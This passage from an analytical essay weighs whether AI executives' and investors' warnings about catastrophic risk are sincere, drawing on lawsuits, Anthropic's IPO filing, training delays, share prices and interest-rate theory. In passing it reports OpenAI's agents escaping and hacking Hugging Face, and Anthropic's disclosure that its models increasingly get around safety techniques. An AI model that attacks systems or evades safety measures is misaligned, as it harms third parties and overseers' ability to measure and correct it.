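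Sacks is right that any company can slow down by itself, and a company that says it can't means that it doesn't want to fall behind. But he told several competitors to *agree*, and competition law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back what they produce. Eight days later, a lawsuit raised this problem. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, at the possible expense of paying subscribers. Anyone can file a weak lawsuit, so this one doesn't prove that pacing is illegal, but it does show that the companies had a practical reason to ask for legal protection, besides any wish to form a cartel.

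His preference for liability is easier to defend. It doesn't require models to wait for approval, and the European Union has chosen something similar. From 9 December 2026, EU rules make software companies liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. But victims can collect only what a company can pay. Anthropic might be valuable enough to pay for the damage from the botnet Amodei fears. No one would be alive to sue after an extinction, and if four billion people died, no company could compensate their families.

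Sacks also disagrees with some of Anthropic's other critics about liability. The Washington Examiner piece listed extra liability among the burdens that would protect Anthropic from competition, but Sacks thinks liability is the right way to discipline the company.

### Beijing and the White House

The Chinese government saw the September appeal as hostile. According to TechRadar, Beijing called it "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei had given Guo some basis for this criticism by warning in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger to the United States and the world.

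If the appeal were mainly a move against China, it would probably concentrate on the dangers of Chinese AI, but Amodei's main example was an attack by American AI agents on an American company, and his plan would limit companies in democratic countries first. He also wants to keep advanced chips out of China, though, which people in Beijing could reasonably see as an attempt to lock in an American lead. The Chinese charge fairly describes part of his programme, but it isn't evidence about whether the agents are dangerous.

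President Trump objected for nearly the opposite reason. He said the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, since "whoever wins AI, wins". Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies dismissed the companies' fears as overblown or self-serving. Both governments want to keep building AI, and each has found a reason to distrust calls to stop, because Beijing sees a slowdown as a way for the United States to hurt China and Trump thinks it would help China.

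### Whether investors are copying each other

Andreessen also offered an explanation that doesn't assume the warnings are dishonest. He called fear of new technology a moral panic, "a social contagion" that convinces people the world is about to end. On this theory, investors are susceptible because they attend the same conferences, back the same companies and often can't judge the technology themselves.

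The numbers in the warnings look copied. Jones's developers and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic both used 10%, but for different disasters over different periods. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, then told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody really knew how to make a sensible one. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, quote him as support for the warnings. Separate calculations of such different risks would be unlikely to produce the same round number. Ten per cent seems to have become the customary figure for a risk that is unlikely but still much too high.

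The arguments also have a common source. Musk and Altman first warned about AI within months of the publication of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and both recommended it. They may have had good reasons for accepting its arguments, but their early warnings are better evidence that Bostrom was persuasive than that they discovered the danger independently.

The agreement of September 2026 looks even more like imitation because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined the other three within about a day. But a reaction to the same event could also explain the timing. The escape of OpenAI's agents had already alarmed others. In late July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,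 and Meta* (2026). On 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called the recent behaviour of AI agents "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). The lawmakers had their own laws to defend, but they can't have been copying Amodei's essay, because he hadn't published it yet.

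Surveys could show how far the worry extends beyond one circle of friends, but no published survey seems to have covered large AI investors as a group. The closest is a poll of 119 chief executives at a Yale summit in June 2023, in which 42% said that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. Most of the executives, including those who weren't worried, ran ordinary businesses and had no special knowledge of AI. Two weeks earlier, newspapers had widely reported that the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement about extinction. Imitation probably best explains much of that 42%.

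AI researchers are better informed. In late 2023 Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, so they may not be typical, and the survey predates the models that now cause alarm. Even so, many worked at universities and few could have owned a significant part of an AI company, so marketing and lobbying don't explain their answers, though imitation might explain some.

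The petition from AI companies' employees is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Many of the signatories presumably own shares, and they asked only for the ability to slow down. We also don't know how many of their colleagues read it and declined to sign.

### Worry without a stake

Some of the speakers, like Tallinn, were worried before they had anything to sell. Altman published his 2015 warning ten months before he helped found OpenAI. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, about accidents with AI systems, while he was at Google in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Musk is a weaker example because he had already invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, when he spoke at MIT in 2014. He said he invested to keep an eye on the technology.

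Their early concern makes it hard to believe that they invented the danger to promote their companies. They could still have found it useful later, since OpenAI and Anthropic both attracted staff by promising to be more careful than their rivals. Jones and Jensen can't use this defence because they invested before they gave their warnings.

Independent experts are also rarer than they seem. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely and has no company to promote, but he was an early investor in Cohere, a Canadian AI start-up. Excluding everyone with any financial connection to AI would rule out many of the people who understand it best.

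Excluding everyone with a financial interest would also exclude many of the sceptics. Andreessen's firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, TIME reports, and light regulation would suit most of them. Mark Zuckerberg, who expressed surprise that the discussion of AI is "so filled with doom", runs a company that is spending enormous sums on it. Axios asked whether Sacks was being hypocritical when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, since he and others on the White House's AI team came from wealthy technology circles. Investors on the other side also have financial interests. Reid Hoffman, whose firm has invested in Anthropic, defended the company against Sacks (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

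More of the visible political money in 2025 came from people who wanted less alarm, which is hard to explain if fear is simply good for business. Gizmodo cites reports that Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into new political groups to spread a favourable message about AI, while Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter. The comparison is rough because election spending and lobbying are different things. In May 2026, technology billionaires persuaded Trump to back away from an executive order on AI (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

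### How much a motive should count

A warning can be true even when the people giving it stand to gain from it. In 1986 DuPont, then the world's largest maker of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits on the chemicals. It stood to profit from selling substitutes, but CFCs were still destroying the ozone layer. Yandle's theory of Baptists and bootleggers likewise explains who supports a ban on alcohol, not whether alcohol is harmful. Samrat X and Sharma apply the point to AI, suggesting that the industry's bosses may be trying to fool the public and that the technology may also kill everyone.

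A warning is weaker evidence when the investor giving it has something to gain. Suppose a sincere investor has a 60% chance of warning the public if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't, while an investor with something to gain would warn in either case. We don't know which kind of investor is warning us, and before the warning we put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%.

| Share of investors who would warn anyway | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Estimate after hearing one |
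|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 25% |
| Half | 1.3 | 13% |
| Nine in ten | 1.04 | 10.4% |
| All | 1.0 | 10% |

However cynical we are about investors, the estimate never falls below the 10% we started with, because at worst the warning is no evidence either way. Even if Amodei profits from fear, it doesn't follow that AI is safe.

A warning would be evidence against the danger only if investors were more likely to warn when the danger wasn't real. That could happen if the owner of a dangerous model kept quiet for fear that the government would shut him down, while the owner of a mediocre one boasted that it could end the world. But nobody had to rely on Altman's word that his agents could carry out an attack, because Hugging Face had already suffered one.

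## What filings, delays and share prices add to the words

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public. It now had to put its warnings in a document that buyers could sue over. Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Many of these risks would apply to any large technology company. For example, Anthropic might lose key staff, run short of computing power, or lose one of the few big customers that supply much of its revenue.

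But Anthropic also wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. Axios, in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, quotes a passage closer to the worry about pace, in which Anthropic warns that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Anthropic describes this as a business risk that "could adversely affect our business".

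### Why companies list everything

American law makes such a statement more serious than an interview. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the company's filing misstated something important or left out something it needed to include. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, although its directors and banks can defend themselves by showing they checked carefully. As the website The State of AI points out, Anthropic had for years had little to lose by talking about existential risk, and doing so helped set it apart from its rivals.

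The same liability encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, because buyers can sue over a danger the company left out but have little to complain about if a listed one never arrives. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) cites Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, as saying that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Since 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required a summary from any company whose risk factors run past 15 pages, partly to discourage such long lists, and Anthropic's run to six times that length.

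Suppose there is a 99% chance that careful lawyers would include a sentence about extinction if the danger is real, and a 90% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.1, so a reader who first thought the danger had a 10% chance of being real should raise that to about 11%.

Anthropic could hardly have left extinction out of its filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. If the filing had omitted the risk, shareholders who lost money could have cited that estimate in a lawsuit. The filing therefore partly repeats his interviews and isn't fully independent evidence of the same fear.

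The law gives a company the least reason to disclose the worst outcome, human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Buyers can also never recover more than the offering price of their shares, however bad the outcome. A company faces much more legal risk if it fails to disclose the possibility of a disaster after which the courts would still be working, such as an attack by runaway AI agents that does $100 billion of damage.

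SpaceX, which went public in June, devoted 38 of the more than 250 pages in its prospectus to risk factors. That is at most about 15%, compared with 28% of Anthropic's prospectus. SpaceX owns xAI, so it faces many of the same dangers as Anthropic. The gap probably reflects the companies' lawyers and public images more than any difference in risk.

### Admissions about the present

Anthropic's statements about what is already happening are more informative than its list of things that could happen. A company can be sued for presenting something that has already happened as a mere possibility. A federal appeals court has let shareholders sue Alphabet and Facebook for describing the exposure or misuse of users' data as hypothetical when, the shareholders alleged, it had already occurred.

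Nolan quotes several statements of this kind. Anthropic wrote that its models produce a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. It added that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also acknowledged that some people "within our organization" worry about existential risk.

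The admission about measurement comes close to a statement against interest. According to Ortutay, Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, so it was telling them that a central part of its appeal may become harder to deliver. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had described a similar problem at his company in September. The two companies can learn from each other, but each was reporting on its own models, so their reports together are stronger evidence than two interviews about the chance of extinction.

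The most useful warning for shareholders may be Anthropic's statement that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If a disaster left most people alive, the company might have to pay for much of the damage itself.

Anthropic also used AI's dangers to sell its shares. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders presented the company as an attempt to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its harms. Ortutay suggests that AI's enormous risk and potential together are in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. A buyer who accepts this pitch may find the risk factors reassuring, because they make the company look honest and its product powerful.

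### What six weeks cost

Five weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), the decision did not follow an incident, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Lotz reported that he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic's lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it.

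The delay would cost Anthropic roughly $13 billion, or 1.1% of its value, if it pushed all future profits back by six weeks and investors treated a dollar next year as worth 10% less than a dollar today. This estimate uses the company's value of about $1.2 trillion at the last close before the announcement. Sataua valued the seven founders' stakes at an average of about $14 billion before the flotation, so their losses on paper would average roughly $155 million.

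The real loss could be much larger if a competitor used the six weeks to take Anthropic's customers, but it could also be close to zero. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) reports that Ygal Arounian, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told clients he didn't expect "material impacts" on revenue unless Anthropic extended the delays, and that investors already expected short delays given the company's record. Anthropic might also have used the spare computing power to serve customers or run other experiments.

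Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic about the schedule, because only the company saw the plan. If building work or a shortage of chips would have held up training until January anyway, Anthropic gave up nothing by delaying. METR's staff inside the company may be able to check this.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to The Straits Times, it has delayed its own staff's full use of one frontier model as well. These pauses may cost Anthropic more than the training delay, because they hold back models that customers could already be paying for. Rob Oliver, an analyst at the bank Baird, cited the rapid adoption of Anthropic's new models as one reason to buy its shares. The longer the company keeps finished models from customers, the harder it is to explain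 the pause as publicity.

Anthropic's first delay may have been its most expensive. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the original Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. In the meantime, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which became the best-known AI product in the world. Nobody knows whether an earlier Claude would have taken its place, and Amodei wanted to impress his audience. Still, Anthropic was then a small company with no product to sell, so it had much more to lose from a six-month delay than it has now from a six-week one.

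OpenAI has also paused training. Kahn (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had given details of a two-week pause and tighter security after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Two weeks without training is expensive for a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing power. But any company whose software had broken into another business would want to find out how, whether or not its managers feared extinction. The pause shows that OpenAI took the incident seriously, but it is weaker evidence of what its leaders expect from future models.

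### Fourteen days

For now, Anthropic will wait only 14 days, as an experiment, before it uses a new model to improve its successors. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let an agency extend it substantially. The Straits Times attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' demand for new models.

Olle Häggström thinks the offer is trivial. He had compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car in fog from 90 km/h to 50, but he now writes that he should have said 85. The revised figure is about right if Anthropic needs eight months to produce each generation of models, because a 14-day delay would then lower the average speed from 90 km/h to 85. A delay of 60 to 90 days would lower it to between 65 and 72.

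Even 85 may be too high, because research continues during the wait. Suppose each new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the last one did. In 14 days with the old model, they do work that would take just under 12 days with the new one. Anthropic therefore loses a little over two days per model, and would lose 10 to 15 under the proposed law. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the 14-day wait would set Anthropic back a week. The wait slows a company most when its models are improving their successors fastest, which makes sense for a rule meant to restrain recursive self-improvement.

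Häggström calculates that the 14-day delays would add up to 84 days over six generations, and he suspects that six is an overestimate. He would normally be grateful for the extra time, but his main complaint is that it is very little compared with what Amodei could do. Amodei has many options, including giving up the attempt to build something that might kill everyone. According to The Straits Times, Amodei argues that even a limited wait keeps a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately.

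Both points have some merit. Two weeks could give staff time to discover that a model behaves badly before it helps to develop its successor, and the experiment might show how to tell safety research from capability research in practice. But Häggström is right that the delay gains little time. A company with no fear of AI could also give up a few days for the sake of appearances, because it would lose so little. Amodei chose to wait 14 days alone but asks for 60 to 90 if everyone has to comply. We would expect that from someone who wants to go slower but is more afraid of losing the race, and also from a company that wants credit for caution while giving up as little as possible.

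### The flotation and the share price

Investors bought Anthropic's shares after having more than three weeks to read about existential risk. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the flotation broke SpaceX's June record of $75 billion. Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) describes strong demand and says that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary investors.

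Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, well below the $2 trillion people had earlier anticipated. The shares then fell for several days and recovered just as quickly.

| Date (2026) | Anthropic's share price |
|---|---|
| Before trading began | $83 (offer price) |
| 19 November, opening | about $111 |
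| 19 November, close | just over $97 |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 |
| 27 November, close | about $92 |
| 30 November, early trading | $98.85 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 |
| 1 December, during trading | about $110 |

Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and closed that day 17% above it (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Five days later they had dropped below it, which Reuters called a striking reversal (*Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels*, 2026). *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) gives that day's closing price and a low of $75.61.

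Amodei's essay appeared on the morning of 30 November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 7% at the opening, and a Reuters article in The Straits Times puts the gain at about 8% in early trading. The shares closed up 15.9%, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), which summarises other outlets' reports. The increase added about $190 billion to the company's value, about 14 times the loss estimated above.

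If the delay caused even a small part of that rise, it is a poor costly signal, because such a signal has to be too expensive for someone who doesn't mean it. A chief executive who saw no reason to fear AI would still postpone a training run if doing so made shareholders richer.

Amodei could fairly reply that he didn't know how investors would react when he made the decision, and whether a sacrifice is sincere depends on what the person expects to lose. But outsiders can't observe what he expected. Every AI company now knows that a short delay needn't hurt its shares, so the next one to announce a six-week delay will deserve less credit for it.

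A rise in share price after a delay would still be good news for safety. AI companies often blame investors for pressing them to hurry. If investors reward a company for waiting, or at least don't punish it, managers who want to slow down face one less obstacle.

### Other reasons for the rise

Several other things happened at about the same time, and any of them could have moved the price more than the delay did.

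Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributes the rise in Anthropic's share price to rumours of a breakthrough in encryption. Reuters had reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about the security of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Investors may have seen this as proof of what the company's models could do, even though a method for breaking codes would also be dangerous.

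金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), a Chinese market report, instead linked the rise to talk of better sales. The analyst Jeff Pu expected Anthropic's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts, to have grown by about 10% in November from $81 billion at the end of October. Baird's Oliver also began covering the company that week, recommending the shares and calling Anthropic a "vehicle for our boldest dreams and deepest fears". OpenAI was struggling to close a funding round, which may have made Anthropic, its largest competitor, look stronger.

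The Nasdaq index also rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). If Anthropic's shares normally move twice as much as the index, the market explains about 3 percentage points of Anthropic's 16% rise. The other 13 must come from news about the company, changes in investors' mood, or both.

Anthropic's shares had also risen by nearly 11% on Friday 27 November, before the essay appeared. With daily movements this large, nobody can detect a 1% loss. The delay could have cost shareholders the full $13 billion while better sales and the rumours added over $200 billion. We can't tell from the price whether investors liked the delay, disliked it or ignored it.

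Investors might even have been relieved, because people in the industry had been sharing alarming rumours about encryption over the weekend, and Amodei then said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Shareholders could also have approved of the decision for ordinary business reasons. Anthropic had warned them that a serious accident involving anyone's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Even an investor who gives no thought to extinction could reasonably accept six weeks of security work to make that less likely.

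Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The government had labelled the company a security risk after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass surveillance at home and fully autonomous weapons. A customer could therefore delay a purchase because of the dispute, the price, or a fear of accidents, and sales figures alone wouldn't show which.

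### Interest rates and the end of the world

Anthropic's disappointing valuation doesn't by itself show that investors feared a catastrophe, because they had plenty of other reasons to pay less. Anthropic was losing a great deal of money, and a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia had just hit technology shares. If the company would be worth $2 trillion without any danger and nothing after a disaster, a value of $1.3 trillion implies a 35% chance of disaster, but only if the danger explains the whole gap. Fear of extinction also wouldn't show up in share prices, because extinction would make cash worthless too.

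Interest rates might show whether investors expect AI to transform the world soon. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish first made this argument in January 2023 and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. People have little use for savings if they expect to die soon or to be much richer soon. In either case they save less and borrow more, so interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. Real interest rates (rates after inflation) should therefore be high if investors expect AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich soon.

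The standard formula for this is

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ / (1 − x)

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the yearly growth in what they can spend, and x is the yearly probability of extinction. The exponent γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With an impatience of 1% and γ equal to 1, the formula gives these rates:

| What people expect | Real interest rate |
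|---|---|
| 2% growth and no catastrophe | 3.0% |
| 2% growth, 10% chance that half of humanity dies within 20 years | 3.3% |
| 2% growth, 10% chance of extinction within 10 years | 4.1% |
| 2% growth, 25% chance of extinction within 10 years | 6.0% |
| 10% growth and no catastrophe | 11.1% |
| 30% growth and no catastrophe | 31.3% |

The second row counts a 10% chance that half of humanity dies as a 5% chance of death for each person, and leaves out any effect on the survivors' incomes.

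When Chow and his colleagues first wrote, inflation-protected 30-year American government bonds paid about 1.5%. They concluded that markets did not expect AI to transform the economy or end the world within a few decades. Their argument works well against the claim that investors confidently expect explosive growth, because rates of 11% or 31% would be obvious.

Interest rates are much less useful for detecting the fears in most investor warnings. Jones's 10% chance of losing half of humanity would raise rates by about a quarter of a percentage point, so he could fully believe his warning and still have no reason to trade on it. Uncertain hopes are just as hard to detect. A 10% chance that AI will make everyone three times as rich in ten years as they would otherwise be would add only about 0.7 percentage points to the ten-year rate.

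Long-term real rates later rose by about one percentage point, with the same kind of bond paying around 2.5% in 2025. That is roughly the rise listed in the table for a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. But government borrowing and central bank policy could easily explain a change of that size, so it would be rash to attribute it to AI.

Economists have tested parts of the argument. Some earlier studies had found little connection between growth and real rates, but Chow and his colleagues used surveys of expected inflation from many countries and found that long-term real rates are higher where people expect faster growth. Joel Slemrod found in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) that Americans saved less when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had set its Doomsday Clock closer to midnight. Both findings support the theory, though the clock moves so seldom that its link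 with saving could be a coincidence.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) ran a more direct test in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, which looked at American bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell, when one might have expected them to rise, and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard theory, this means investors came to expect slower growth, or thought extinction and extreme abundance less likely than before. Perhaps the new models disappointed them. But the study covers few releases, and over several weeks bond yields also respond to inflation figures and central banks.

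One difficulty with the theory is that fear of a disaster people would survive pushes interest rates down. Such a disaster would leave them poorer, so they have a reason to save more now. Economists have long used the fear of wars and depressions to explain why safe bonds pay so little. Fear of extinction and hope for explosive growth push rates up, so if an investor has all three in mind, the effects could roughly cancel out.

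People who expect to lose their jobs to AI might also save more. Caleb Maresca (2025) modelled a related motive in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In his model, households compete to be wealthy when advanced AI arrives because their wealth then determines how much AI labour they control. He found that one-year interest rates would still rise, to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. If his model is right, saving for an automated future doesn't explain why rates have stayed low.

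Chow and his colleagues note that anyone who thinks the market is wrong can bet against it, for example by borrowing for the long term at today's rates. If AI brings rapid growth, rates rise and the bet pays. A bet on extinction is less attractive, because it makes money only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the winnings. A fund manager who waits ten years for that will probably lose his clients first. Ordinary people who expect extinction can borrow and spend more now, but banks limit how much they will lend. A few worried investors are therefore unlikely to move the roughly $30 trillion market for American government bonds.

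For disasters that leave survivors to make claims, insurance prices would be better evidence of the risk than share prices. An insurer that covers damage by AI agents has to estimate how often they will cause it, and loses money if the estimate is too low. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some of their policies. They were mostly worried that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. Outsiders could learn more about the danger of a botnet like the one Amodei fears from a published price for insuring against it than from Anthropic's share price.
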